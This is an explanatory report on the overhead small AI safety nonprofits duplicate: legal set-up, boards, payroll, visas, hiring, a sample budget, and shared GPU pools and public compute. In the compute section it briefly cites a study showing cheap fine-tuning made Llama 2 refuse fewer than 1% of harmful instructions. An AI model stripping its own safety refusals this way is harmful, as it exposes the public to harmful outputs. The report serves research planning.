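# Duplicated overhead and shared infrastructure for small AI safety organizations

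## Why small AI safety organizations repeat the same costs

AI safety organizations work to reduce the chance that artificial intelligence causes serious harm through accidents, misuse or a loss of human control over advanced systems. Some do technical research, such as testing what AI models can do, studying their internal workings (interpretability), or looking for training methods that make them behave as their developers intend. Others write policy proposals, advise governments, campaign, or train newcomers to the field. Some of these groups are part of large AI companies, universities or governments. Many of the rest are independent nonprofits with fewer than twenty staff.

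A nonprofit of five people needs much the same administrative setup as a nonprofit of fifty. It needs a legal entity that can receive grants, a board, a bank account, bookkeeping, payroll, employment contracts, insurance and somewhere to work. If it does technical research, it also needs computing power ("compute"). When each small organization arranges all of this for itself, the field pays for the same things many times over.

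### How many organizations there are, and how small

The newest full count is from September 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists 67 active technical organizations with about 604 full-time-equivalent staff, and 49 non-technical organizations, in areas such as policy, governance and advocacy, with about 500 staff. A few organizations, including Google DeepMind and the research institute Epoch AI, appear on both lists, so the number of distinct organizations is closer to 110 than to the combined total of 116.

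Most AI safety organizations are very small. The median active technical group in McAleese's table has five staff, and all but eight groups have fewer than twenty. Those eight, which include the safety teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute, employ about two-fifths of all the technical staff. Non-technical groups are a little larger, with a median of eight staff, but 38 of the 45 that McAleese lists by name have fewer than twenty. The typical technical group doesn't seem to be getting bigger. McAleese fitted growth curves to the technical data and found that the number of organizations grew by 24% a year and the number of staff by 21%. If both fits are about right, the field has grown by adding organizations, and the average one has shrunk slightly.

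These numbers are rough. McAleese found organizations with an AI search tool and estimated their staff from their websites. In the comments on the post, a member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said it had about 18 technical staff, not the ten listed in the table, and that many Chinese groups were missing. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge said the table overcounted the centre by listing 25 staff, of whom perhaps a quarter do relevant work. The lists also include professors' research groups and a few people working alone. A university group can usually rely on the university's administration, so fewer than 110 organizations have to run their own.

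A more recent attempt at a count ran into similar problems. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* comes from a contractor who mapped the field in spring 2026 for MATS, a research training program that planned to publish the results later that year. The contractor found the same people in senior posts at several organizations, and many websites with a statement of concern and a contact address but no sign of further activity. Other organizations spend only part of their effort on AI, which makes it hard to decide how much of their staff and budget to include.

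### A few funders and many charities

Most of these nonprofits have little to sell, so they live mainly on grants, and a handful of funders provide most of the money. The 2025 entries in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest by a small grantmaking platform, add up to about $566 million. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, gave $409 million of that, or 72%. Manifund warns that many of its figures are best guesses and that some money is counted twice because funders sometimes give through each other.

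Expected funding for 2026 is roughly $1.85 billion, including about $1 billion from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's share would fall to a little over half, largely because Manifund expects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $200 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. The funders also overlap. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, long financed by the programmer Jaan Tallinn, added Moskovitz as a second funder for its main 2026 round. He is supplying $29 million of the $63 million that the round recommended for 114 organizations, most of them working on risks from AI. The average grant is about $550,000 per organization.

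In 2023 Ozzie Gooen, who runs a very small research nonprofit, wrote that effective altruism had an unusual combination of very few funders and a mass of small organizations. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and AI safety has drawn heavily on its donors. A foundation that funds a hundred charities usually ends up paying for a hundred sets of accounts, a little in each grant, whereas a company with a hundred teams would normally give them one finance department.

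There are reasons to accept some of that waste. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, who founded the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared research center, argue that AI safety has no settled framework and that the most useful lines of research may not exist yet. On that view, it makes sense to back many groups with different ideas and expect some to fail. This supports keeping research independent, but it doesn't obviously justify a separate payroll system for every group. The case for sharing overhead depends largely on this distinction between research and administration.

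The main funder, Coefficient Giving, is trying to create more organizations. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking wrote that when an organization should exist and does not, helping to create it is part of the job. The same post launched *Project Tailwind*, a public call for founders of new AI safety initiatives. The first grants are $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, and the next are $2 million to $20 million over 18 to 36 months. According to the project's *Frequently Asked Questions*, applicants for the larger grants must have a legal entity or be ready to set one up quickly, though they may use an established charity's status instead. In the same guidance, Coefficient Giving says that joining an existing organization is sometimes better, partly because a larger organization can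 get more done for each dollar. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that began making grants at scale in 2026, offers $20,000 to $200,000 to start a new project or organization.

A few organizations are becoming large enough to avoid the problem. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million in 2026 for Resolution, a new alignment research organization, and recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which had about ten staff in McAleese's count. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity with a $68 million renewal over three years. Organizations with that much money can easily afford a finance team. Duplicated overhead mostly burdens the many groups that receive a few hundred thousand dollars at a time.

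More donors may be on the way. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection covers all causes, not only AI safety, and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their planned stock market listings. More donors would make the field less dependent on one foundation, and would probably also fund more small organizations, each of which would have to set up its own administration.

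### Overhead, fixed costs and the back office

Overhead is spending that keeps an organization running but is not research, such as accounts, legal advice, payroll, insurance and rent. A fixed cost is one that stays about the same however many researchers the organization has. Some overhead is close to fixed, such as an annual audit, because the auditor has to examine one set of accounts whether the charity employs four people or fourteen. Rent is also overhead, but it rises with the number of desks.

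The back office is the staff and systems that handle finance, payroll, contracts, legal compliance and personnel matters. A large nonprofit has a department for this work, but in a nonprofit of four people it may take up a day or two of a founder's week. Much of the cost then never appears in the accounts as overhead, because the organization records that time as a researcher's salary. Fox and colleagues say one obstacle for new groups is that promising researchers lose time from their core work to tasks such as setting up a legal structure that can receive grants.

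A short calculation shows why fixed costs weigh most on small organizations. Suppose an organization's fixed overhead is $100,000 a year, a figure chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| Annual budget | Fixed costs | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% |
| $5 million | $100,000 | 2% |

Ten organizations of the smaller size have the same combined budget as one of the larger, but together they spend $1 million on fixed costs where the single organization spends $100,000. The ten could save at most $900,000 by sharing everything, and they would save less than that because a bookkeeper has more to do for ten teams than for one. If serving each team added $40,000 to a shared base of $100,000, the joint bill would be $500,000 and they would save $500,000. Sharing saves money, roughly, when serving one more team costs less than that team would spend on its own.

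The smaller budget in the table is plausible. It is close to the average grant in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, although many recipients also have other income. Some funders also limit how much of a grant may go to overhead. According to Manifund, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, set a 10% cap in a 2026 call for AI projects, with grants typically between $30,000 and $100,000. Under that cap, a $100,000 grant provides at most $10,000 for overhead, so a team funded only by such grants would need ten at once to cover the assumed $100,000 in overhead.

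### Legal status, services and space

Small organizations can share three kinds of thing, and they can share each without the others.

An organization with legal status is a registered entity that can sign contracts, employ people and receive charitable gifts. In the United States the usual form is a 501(c)(3) organization, named after the section of the tax code that exempts charities from income tax. A team without this status can work under a charity that has it.

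Services are back-office work such as bookkeeping, payroll, drafting contracts and handling visas. An organization with its own charitable status can still buy these from an outside firm or get them from another nonprofit. For example, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative manages research-support expenses for 26 research groups, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*.

Physical space means desks and meeting rooms, and often meals and events. Organizations can share it with no legal tie beyond a membership or rental agreement, so two charities can work in the same room for years and keep separate boards and bank accounts.

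LISA opened in London in September 2023 and soon housed several separate organizations, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and Leap Labs. In their early description of the center, Fox and colleagues offered residents desks, meeting rooms, catering, and help with immigration and operations. They listed fiscal sponsorship, the sharing of legal status, and a service that would formally employ residents' staff only as "upcoming". A group could therefore have a desk and practical help but still have to handle its own legal set-up.

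Three arrangements for sharing have become common, and each combines these elements differently.

Under fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives and controls money for a project that has no charitable status of its own, usually for a percentage fee. The project can use the sponsor's legal status and often gets some back-office services, but it normally finds its own workplace.

In a shared office, several organizations split the cost of rent, equipment and meals, sometimes with a subsidy from a funder. A shared office that also runs events, visitor programs or other support for research, as LISA does, is a research hub.

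An umbrella institution is one legal entity, or a closely tied group of entities, that hosts several teams with their own names and leaders. Umbrella institutions typically provide legal status and a full back office, and some also provide office space.

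## Legal set-up, accounts, boards and hiring

A team without these arrangements has to build its own administration, mostly in its first year. In *Fiscal sponsorship, ops support, or incubation?*, two first-time founders of an AI safety nonprofit describe their first month. They wrote a founders' agreement and a funding proposal, set up their working tools, and then hit what they called their first bottleneck, giving the project a legal form. One option was to use a firm that could register an entity within a couple of weeks.

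Registering an entity is the quick part. Charitable status takes months, and several later steps depend on it.

### Incorporation and charitable status

In the United States, the founders first create a nonprofit corporation in one state by filing articles of incorporation and paying a fee that varies by state. They then apply to the IRS, the federal tax authority, for 501(c)(3) status, using one of two forms. The fees and size limits below come from *How to Apply for 501(c)(3) Status*, a guide by the company-formation firm Inc Authority, and the IRS gave the waiting times in early 2026.

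| | Form 1023 | Form 1023-EZ |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $600 | $275 |
| Limit on yearly receipts | None | $50,000 in each of the next three years |
| Limit on assets | None | $250,000 |
| Time in which the IRS decides 80% of cases | 191 days | 22 days, or 120 if the case needs further review |

The short form is of little use to most new AI safety organizations. Project Tailwind's first grants start at $200,000, and even BlueDot Impact's smallest grants, $20,000, leave room under the form's limit for only $30,000 of other income in a year. Nearly everyone who plans to pay a salary has to file the long form and wait about half a year. In early 2026, the IRS had not assigned an examiner to any long-form application received after September 8, 2025.

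A new organization can ask the IRS to review its application for tax exemption sooner. According to the IRS's *Applying for exemption*, one acceptable reason is a pending grant whose loss would harm the organization's ability to keep operating. That could describe many AI safety start-ups, since a single grant often covers their whole budget, but the IRS decides case by case and applications on the short form do not qualify. Approval is normally backdated to the day of incorporation if the founders apply within 27 months, so donations made during the wait can become deductible later. A cautious foundation may still refuse to pay a grant while the organization's status is uncertain, which is one of the main reasons new teams look for a fiscal sponsor.

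In England and Wales, charities register with the regulator, the Charity Commission, which charges no fee. A charity must usually register once its income passes £5,000 a year. The choice between the two main legal forms affects how soon founders can start. A charitable company can be formed at Companies House, the company registry, within a few days. It is legally a charity from that date and can apply to the tax authority, HMRC, for tax relief. A charitable incorporated organization (CIO) doesn't exist until the Commission registers it. As Chambers' *Charity registration delays* points out, a company therefore suits founders in a hurry better, although it still has to register with the Commission, and a funder may insist on seeing the registration before it pays.

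The application is mostly paperwork. The Charity Commission's *How to register a charity (CC21b)* requires a governing document, bank details, the trustees' names and addresses, and a declaration that each trustee has signed by hand. Every applicant except a CIO must also prove an income above £5,000, for which a formal offer from a recognized funder is enough. The Commission warns that it may take up to 45 working days just to ask for more information. Two of its reasons for asking are likely to affect AI safety groups: a charitable purpose that is new or unusual, and generic text, including text from AI tools, that does not describe the particular charity. The Commission's head of registration made the same complaint about generic text in 2025, according to Civil Society's *Commission considers using AI as charity applications surge to 1,000 a month* (2025).

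Many applications to register a charity do not succeed at the first attempt. The Charity Commission's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) records 11,759 applications and 4,650 new registrations in the year to March 2026, about 40 registrations for every 100 applications. The year before, the Commission received 9,836 applications and registered 5,046 charities, according to *Charity Commission caseload issues continue* by the law firm Stone King. Neither year's figures give a success rate, because some applications were still waiting at the end of the year and some applicants withdrew or applied twice. Decisions have also become slower. Stone King (2026) reports that the Commission made 80% of its decisions on registrations, permissions and requests for advice within 30 working days, down from 86% a year earlier.

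On these figures, a straightforward application takes perhaps six weeks in Britain and more than six months in the United States. The delay matters more than the fees, which are minor in both countries, because a new organization may have no income and its founders no salary while they wait.

### Bank account, board and policies

An organization needs a bank account before it can accept a grant, and a British charity needs one before it can apply for registration in the usual way. Opening one can be slow. Stone King says that in the Charity Commission's latest survey of trustees, 13% of charities reported difficulty opening an account and over a third had some concern about their bank. A new organization with foreign donors and no trading history, like many in AI safety, probably has more trouble than the average charity, since banks check where money comes from.

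The board is legally responsible for the organization. American nonprofits call its members directors, and British charities call them trustees. When two people found an organization, they often want to sit on the board and also draw a salary. Many American states allow this, with some limits on how many directors may be paid. British trustees are normally volunteers, and applicants have to tell the Charity Commission if any trustee, or anyone connected to one, will benefit personally. Paying a trustee can require the Commission's consent, and Stone King says such requests now face long waits. British founders who want salaries therefore usually recruit other people as trustees and work under them as employees.

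This gives the trustees the power to dismiss the founders, so it matters who they are. A field of about 110 organizations with three to five board members each needs 330 to 550 people, or fewer if some sit on several boards. Board members should understand accounts, have time to read board papers, and be independent enough to disagree with the founders. Money helps less with boards than with any other part of the set-up, because most board members are unpaid.

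The board then has to adopt policies on who may sign contracts and approve payments, how members declare conflicts of interest, how staff claim expenses, and how the organization handles personal data and complaints. Templates exist for all of these, but founders still tend to put them off. An operations specialist who wrote about first-year mistakes in 2026 listed the lack of a board, decision rights and basic policies first. The specialist wrote that founders feel these are premature until a funder, a new employee or a dispute forces them to address the matter. The second mistake was delaying the compliance work that allows an organization to take money and hire people lawfully. The others were having no regular way of coordinating work and hiring people in the wrong order.

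The specialist had 12 years of experience in other sectors but was new to AI safety and asked readers for corrections, so the list is only a reasonable guess about AI safety groups. It does fit the field in one respect, because researchers lead most of these organizations and few of them have run anything before.

### Accounts, audit, insurance and payroll

Bookkeeping is a little harder for a grant-funded group than for a small business of the same size, because grants are often restricted funds and the accounts have to show that the group spent each one on its stated purpose. An organization with four staff and five grants restricted to different purposes has to track five separate balances.

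American charities also file a yearly return with the IRS, usually a version of Form 990. According to the IRS's *Topics for tax-exempt organizations ahead of May 15* (2026), it is due on the 15th day of the fifth month after the financial year ends, which is May 15 for organizations that use the calendar year. Organizations still waiting for charitable status must file too. British charities send accounts to the Charity Commission, and charitable companies also send them to Companies House.

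In an audit, an outside accountant examines an organization's records and gives an opinion on whether its accounts are fair. Small organizations can often avoid one. California, where many AI safety groups work, requires audits of charities with yearly revenue of $2 million or more, excluding government grants. In England and Wales, a charity below the audit threshold can have an independent examiner do a lighter, cheaper review instead. A four-person group will usually be under the limit in both places, although a funder can require an audit as a condition of its grant. The full cost of an audit therefore begins all at once, when the group grows past the limit or wins a large award.

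Small organizations also duplicate insurance costs. British law requires employers to insure against claims from injured staff, and most American states require workers' compensation cover. Many groups add liability insurance for the board, partly because good candidates ask about it before they agree to join. One policy for an organization of 40 people normally costs much less than ten policies for organizations of four, because insurers have to assess and administer each contract.

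Payroll is simple when everyone lives in the same place. An American employer withholds income tax, pays its share of social security contributions, and usually has to register separately in each state where an employee works. A remote team of four can easily need three or four registrations, each with its own forms and deadlines. A British employer registers once with HMRC and must also enroll most staff in a pension. Inexpensive payroll software does the arithmetic in both countries, but a founder still has to set it up and handle the correspondence.

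Nonprofits already share some of these costs by hiring the same outside firms, though a small organization can't get a board this way. Jitasa, an American bookkeeping company, has advertised more than 1,500 nonprofit clients and more than 300 employees. If most of those employees work on client accounts, the average client uses about a fifth of one employee's time.

### Hiring as a repeated cost

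Most set-up costs arise once, but recruitment recurs with every vacancy and takes up the time of the people who can judge research. Using only assumed figures, the table below estimates the staff hours for one open recruitment round for a researcher.

| Step | Assumed amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the job, writing and circulating the advertisement | | 10 |
| Reading applications | 120, at 5 minutes each | 10 |
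| Designing a work test | | 8 |
| Marking work tests | 30, at 30 minutes each | 15 |
| First interviews | 12, at 1 hour each | 12 |
| Final interviews | 4 candidates, 2 interviewers, 2 hours each | 16 |
| Supervising trial work | 2 candidates, 8 hours each | 16 |
| References, offer and contract | | 8 |
| Scheduling and replies to candidates | | 15 |
| **Total** | | **110** |

That is almost three working weeks for one hire. A larger organization often fills two or three posts from a similar process, which cuts the hours per hire by half or more. It also has other people to do the scheduling. In a new organization the two founders do everything, and a round that ends without a suitable candidate takes nearly as much of their time as one that succeeds.

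Candidates also repeat work, because the same people tend to apply to several AI safety groups and each group sets its own test. Assuming each hiring round takes 110 hours, ten groups looking for similar researchers in the same season would spend 1,100 hours between them. Reading applications, designing and marking tests, and scheduling account for 48 of each group's 110 hours. The groups could in principle do that part once, which would save at most 432 hours, or 39%. In practice the saving would be smaller, since a shared pool would hold more applicants than any single round and the groups would disagree about what to test. Each group would still want to hold its own interviews. Some fiscal sponsors, including the research organization Rethink Priorities, help the projects they host with recruitment.

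The operations specialist argues that a researcher who founds an organization should often look early for someone to run operations, since otherwise the founder gives up research to do that work badly. However, the budget at the end of this section suggests that a four-person group does not have enough operations work to fill a job.

### Staff abroad and visas

AI safety groups recruit internationally, so many soon want to hire someone who lives in another country. The person can work as an independent contractor, which is cheap and quick to arrange. But if they work full time under the organization's direction, the authorities may treat them as an employee and demand unpaid taxes and benefits. The organization can instead register as an employer in that country, but this rarely makes sense for one person. A third option is an employer of record, a firm that already has an entity there. It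 formally employs the person and bills the nonprofit for the salary plus a monthly fee.

To move a foreign hire to the United States, an employer can petition for an H-1B, the main American visa for foreign professionals. Most employers are subject to an annual cap and have to enter a lottery for a place. According to National Law Review's *H-1B Program Update* (2026), new rules weight that lottery toward better-paid jobs. This puts nonprofits that pay less than technology companies at a disadvantage. Universities, nonprofits affiliated with them, and nonprofit research organizations are exempt from the cap and can file at any time of year.

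The ordinary government fees are about $2,000 to $5,000 per H-1B petition (Pavithran, 2026, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*). Since September 2025, the US government has tried to add a far larger charge in two ways.

The first was President Trump's proclamation *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (White House, 2025), which barred new H-1B workers from entering the country unless their employer paid $100,000. AIP, a federation of physics societies, pointed out that it had no general exemption for research nonprofits or universities. The charge generally did not apply to people already in the United States on student visas, or to ordinary renewals. In June 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled for 20 states that had sued and voided the charge as an unlawful tax. In July an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling while it considers the government's appeal,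 according to Barnes & Thornburg's *First Circuit Denies Government's Request to Stay Decision*. Another federal court, in Washington, D.C., had found the charge lawful in December 2025, and NPZ Law Group's *The $100,000 H-1B Fee Is Blocked Again* (2026) warns that the appeals courts may disagree. The president extended the proclamation for another year in September 2026, so the charge could return if the government wins.

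The second is a regulation that the Department of Homeland Security proposed in August 2026. *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would add $103,265 to the existing fees for every petition that falls under the cap. Comments closed on September 24. Neither small size nor nonprofit status alone would exempt an employer (Alston & Bird, 2026). Employers that are exempt from the cap would not pay the new fee, and Seyfarth (2026) lists nonprofit research organizations among them.

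An AI safety group's case for the exemption therefore depends largely on what it does. A nonprofit that mainly carries out interpretability research has a good case, an advocacy group has a weak one, and a training program falls somewhere between. For a group without the exemption, the proposed fee for one foreign employee would equal almost a fifth of the average grant in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. A new research organization generally needs its tax-exempt status confirmed before it can claim to be a nonprofit research organization, so the half-year wait for the tax authority can also delay its first foreign hire. A team inside a university or an established research institute can avoid that wait.

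A British charity needs a sponsor licence from the Home Office before it can bring in most skilled workers. It has to name people responsible for the licence, keep records on each sponsored worker, and report changes such as a resignation. For each hire it issues a certificate of sponsorship and usually pays a skills charge for every year of the visa. Charities pay the lower licence fee for small companies, which rose to £574 in April 2025. These charges are small compared with the American proposals, but each legal entity needs its own licence. Ten small charities that each want one foreign researcher therefore need ten licences and ten sets of records, while ten teams in a single charity can share one licence.

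### Research on overhead and size

Nonprofits' accounts provide less clear evidence than one might expect that administration is a greater burden on small organizations, largely because the accounts are of poor quality.

Gregory and Howard (2009), in *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, describe a study in which the Urban Institute and Indiana University examined more than 220,000 American nonprofit tax returns and surveyed 1,500 organizations with revenue above $100,000. More than a third reported no fundraising costs, and one in eight reported no management or general expenses. Hardly any organization can run without management, so many of these returns must have been wrong. Gregory and Howard argue that funders expect unrealistically low overhead, and nonprofits respond by underspending on administration and underreporting what they spend. Comparing small and large nonprofits using such returns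 could easily hide real economies of scale or suggest false ones.

Eckhart-Queenan, Etzel and Prasad (2016), in *Pay-What-It-Takes Philanthropy*, used better data on far fewer organizations. They calculated the indirect costs (those that do not belong to any single program) of 20 well-known nonprofits. These ranged from 21% to 89% of direct costs, with a median of 40%. Much of the variation followed the kind of work each nonprofit did. Twenty organizations are too few to separate the effect of size from the effect of the work, and well-known nonprofits are weak evidence about groups of four people.

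Neither study shows that overhead falls as nonprofits grow. The case for economies of scale in AI safety rests instead on the fact that each legal entity needs its own tax return, board and insurance policy. This is good evidence for savings on those items, but it doesn't give an overall percentage. A 10% overhead cap like the Foresight Institute's may be too low, since it is less than half the lowest rate in the second study's sample, although the two percentages may not have the same base.

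### A first-year budget for four people

The following budget is for an imaginary technical research nonprofit in the United States. Two founders work all year, and two researchers join at the start of the fourth month. One researcher is a recent foreign graduate of an American university who can start on a student work permit but needs an H-1B petition later in the year. By then, the organization has its tax status and is exempt from the H-1B cap. At an assumed annual salary of $120,000 per person, plus an assumed 20% for taxes and benefits, pay comes to $504,000. The budget leaves out compute, travel and payment for trial work.

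| Overhead in cash | One-off | Yearly | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| State incorporation and registrations | $500 | | Assumed |
| Form 1023 fee | $600 | | Published fee |
| Lawyer for bylaws and tax application | $6,000 | | Assumed |
| Contract templates and staff policies | $3,000 | | Assumed |
| Four laptops | $10,000 | | Assumed |
| Government fees for one H-1B petition | $3,500 | | Middle of reported range |
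| Immigration lawyer | $4,000 | | Assumed |
| Bookkeeping and annual return | | $15,000 | Assumed |
| Payroll service | | $2,500 | Assumed |
| Insurance | | $6,000 | Assumed |
| Software and bank charges | | $6,000 | Assumed |
| Legal advice | | $4,000 | Assumed |
| Desks, 42 months in total at $600 | | $25,200 | Assumed |
| **Total** | **$27,600** | **$58,700** | |

Cash overhead is $86,300, about 15% of the $590,300 total budget. This is roughly the figure a funder would see in the accounts. It excludes the founders' own time, and all the hours below are assumed.

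| Founder time | Hours | When it recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation, tax application and bank account | 80 | One-off |
| Recruiting a board and writing policies | 60 | One-off |
| Setting up accounts, payroll and insurance | 50 | One-off |
| Office, equipment and visa | 40 | Mostly one-off |
| Two recruitment rounds | 220 | With each hire |
| Finance and payroll, 4 hours a week for 48 weeks | 192 | Yearly |
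| Board meetings | 48 | Yearly |
| Annual return and grant reports | 40 | Yearly |
| **Total** | **730** | |

This is 40% of one founder's time, if we also assume a working year of 1,800 hours. At the founders' cost of $80 an hour, that time is worth $58,400. Moving that sum from research salaries to overhead raises total overhead to $144,700, a quarter of the budget. Overhead is then 32% of direct costs, the measure used in the study of 20 nonprofits, and somewhat below that study's median.

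Some of the $144,700 would grow with the number of staff under any legal structure. Excluding desks, laptops, visa and recruitment, and the founder time spent on them, leaves about $81,000, which is the part closest to a fixed cost. Nearly half of that is founder time. A team that shares a legal entity and back office could save much of the $81,000, minus whatever it pays for the service.

The result is sensitive to a few assumptions. If the funder asked for an audit at, say, $12,000, cash overhead would rise by 14%. If the organization did advocacy instead of research and had to pay the proposed H-1B fee, the fee alone would more than double cash overhead.

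In the second year, the full overhead, including founder time and one more recruitment round, falls to about 15% of a $638,000 budget, because the one-off costs are gone and all four people work for the full twelve months. The continuing administrative work, including that round, takes 390 hours, less than a quarter of a full-time job. A full-time operations manager would have too little to do, and would need to know bookkeeping, employment law, visas and recruitment. A group of this size has more use for a few hours a week from several specialists.

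## Compute and research software

The four-person budget leaves out compute, which can cost a technical team as much as its staff. Anthropic gives each researcher on its four-month safety fellowship about $15,000 of compute a month (Almeida, 2026, *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute*). The stipend is $3,850 a week, or roughly $16,700 a month. At the same rate of compute use, the imaginary nonprofit's four people would need $720,000 of compute a year, compared with $576,000 for their pay.

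Some useful work is far cheaper. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in San Francisco runs a computing cluster for outside researchers and lists projects that have used it. In one, Pranav Gade and colleagues showed that a few hundred dollars was enough to make Meta's Llama 2 model refuse fewer than 1% of harmful instructions. Teams therefore differ much more in their compute needs than in their bookkeeping needs, and a team's compute needs can change sharply from month to month.

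### What a small team buys

Technical teams mostly rent graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, from cloud companies. They need GPUs when they retrain a model or study its internal workings, since both require a copy of the model. Use is usually measured in GPU-hours, with one GPU-hour being one GPU used for one hour. NAIRR's *Generalized Resource Estimation*, a guide for applicants to the American public computing program, calculates GPU-hours by multiplying the number of runs by the hours per run and the GPUs per run. For example, twenty runs of ten hours on eight GPUs come to 1,600 GPU-hours.

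Cloud GPU prices vary widely. ExCALIBUR (2024), a British research computing program, put an Amazon server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs at about $100 an hour, or $12.50 per GPU. Smaller cloud companies have often charged much less. At $3 per GPU-hour, the price assumed in all the examples below, the 1,600 hours would cost $4,800.

Developers of commercial models such as Claude and GPT don't hand out copies, so a team that tests these models pays for each call by the number of tokens (pieces of words) it sends and receives. Testing one model on 500 tasks, five times each, at 50,000 tokens per attempt, takes 125 million tokens. At an assumed $5 per million, that is $625 for one model and $6,250 for ten. Storage for datasets, model copies and logs adds a smaller cost.

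All of these costs grow with use. Ten teams sharing an account would need as many GPU-hours and tokens as they would with separate accounts, though they might negotiate a discount.

Each team also needs someone to install software, create user accounts, run the scheduler that decides which job goes next, find out why jobs crashed, and protect passwords, access keys and sensitive results. Suppose this takes a third of an engineer's time in each team, and an engineer costs $144,000 a year, the same as the staff in the earlier budget. Five teams would spend $240,000 a year between them. If one full-time engineer could run a joint system for all five, they would save $96,000 a year. They would also have a specialist instead of relying, as small teams usually do, on whichever researcher is best with computers.

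The two remaining repeated costs are reserved GPUs that stand idle and the code that each team writes to run its tests.

### Why uneven demand favors a shared pool

Cloud companies usually charge less per hour to customers who reserve GPUs for months, but they bill for every hour, used or not. Suppose five teams each need eight GPUs in a busy week and one in a quiet week, and each week has a one-in-four chance of being busy for each team. A team that reserves enough for its busy weeks pays for eight GPUs and uses an average of 2.75 (¼ × 8 + ¾ × 1). Together, the five teams pay for 40 GPUs and use an average of 13.75.

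If five teams share a pool of GPUs and each is busy in a quarter of weeks, independently of the others, the chance that exactly *k* of them are busy in a given week is C(5, *k*) × 0.25^*k* × 0.75^(5−*k*), where C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* teams from five. All five are busy in about one week in a thousand. A pool of 26 GPUs can serve three busy teams and two quiet ones, and a pool of 19 can serve two busy and three quiet.

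| Arrangement | GPUs reserved | Average use | Weeks a year with too few GPUs | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate reservations | 40 | 34% | 0 | $1,051,000 |
| Larger pool | 26 | 53% | 0.8 | $683,000 |
| Smaller pool | 19 | 72% | 5.4 | $499,000 |

The larger pool saves about $368,000, or 35%, but some jobs have to wait in roughly one week a year. The smaller pool saves more than half, but some jobs have to wait about every ten weeks.

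The saving depends on the teams' busy weeks being independent. They are not entirely independent, because researchers submit to the same few conferences and many want to test an important new model in the week it comes out. If all five teams were always busy at the same time, they would need 40 GPUs with or without a pool.

Teams can also avoid idle capacity by renting GPUs by the hour. In the example, the larger pool is cheaper than hourly rental only if the hourly price is above $5.67, nearly twice the reserved price. For the smaller pool, the threshold is $4.15. A pool therefore makes most sense when hourly rental is expensive or when teams can't rely on getting GPUs. Foresight Institute's *Local Compute*, a call for proposals to build computing setups outside the large clouds, describes most projects as renting, with prices rising and future access uncertain.

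### The CAIS cluster and the National Deep Inference Fabric

The CAIS cluster is the clearest example of a compute pool built for AI safety. It offers free access to 256 Nvidia A100 chips, an older model than the H100, and has a team that helps users. The cluster supported 77 papers in 2024, according to CAIS's *Center for AI Safety 2024 Year in Review*, and had served around 350 researchers in total by then. Running every chip all year would give about 2.2 million GPU-hours, so those papers used at most about 29,000 each on average.

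Most small organizations can't join it now, because by September 2025 CAIS was taking new outside applications only from researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization. *Schmidt Sciences Offers Up to $5M for Trustworthy AI Research* (Griffin, 2026) describes a call with one tier of up to $1 million and another of $1 million to $5 million or more. Applicants could also request money for compute or time on Schmidt Sciences' own machines, so a team that wins such a grant probably already has the compute it needs.

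The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers share models as well as chips. Northeastern University developed it with the supercomputing center at the University of Illinois, as NDIF's *The Fabric* explains, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds it. NDIF keeps large open models loaded on its machines, so many people can use one copy of a model. Researchers remotely submit experiments that read or change the model's internal calculations as it runs, then receive the results.

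Hosting a large model is expensive for a single team. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 810 gigabytes, but a server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. A team would need two such servers, which would cost about $420,000 a year, just to keep the model available. Five teams hosting their own copies would spend $2.1 million a year.

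NDIF advertises free remote access for researchers and students. It hosts Llama-3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024 and which is old by the field's standards, but users can also have other open models loaded on demand. NDIF is most useful for interpretability research on open models, and it can't help with commercial models whose developers keep the parameters private.

### Public computing programs

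The United States and Britain each have a program that gives researchers free time on public supercomputers. Small nonprofits can apply, but neither program pays for staff.

| Route | What a project gets | Time to access |
|---|---|---|
| US start-up project | One resource for up to 3 months | Review within 2 weeks |
| US research project | No fixed maximum, used within 12 months | Up to 3 months for a decision, then 1–3 weeks of set-up |
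| UK Gateway route | 10,000 GPU-hours, used within 3 months | About 1 month |
| UK open access call (closed July 2026) | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours over 6 or 12 months | At least 5 weeks after the deadline |

The American program is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists nonprofits and universities among eligible applicants and AI safety as a focus area. Start-up companies are eligible only if they have federal grants. A newer list of focus areas, in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), includes interpretability, security and trust. Users must work through an eligible organization in the United States, though few resources require citizenship.

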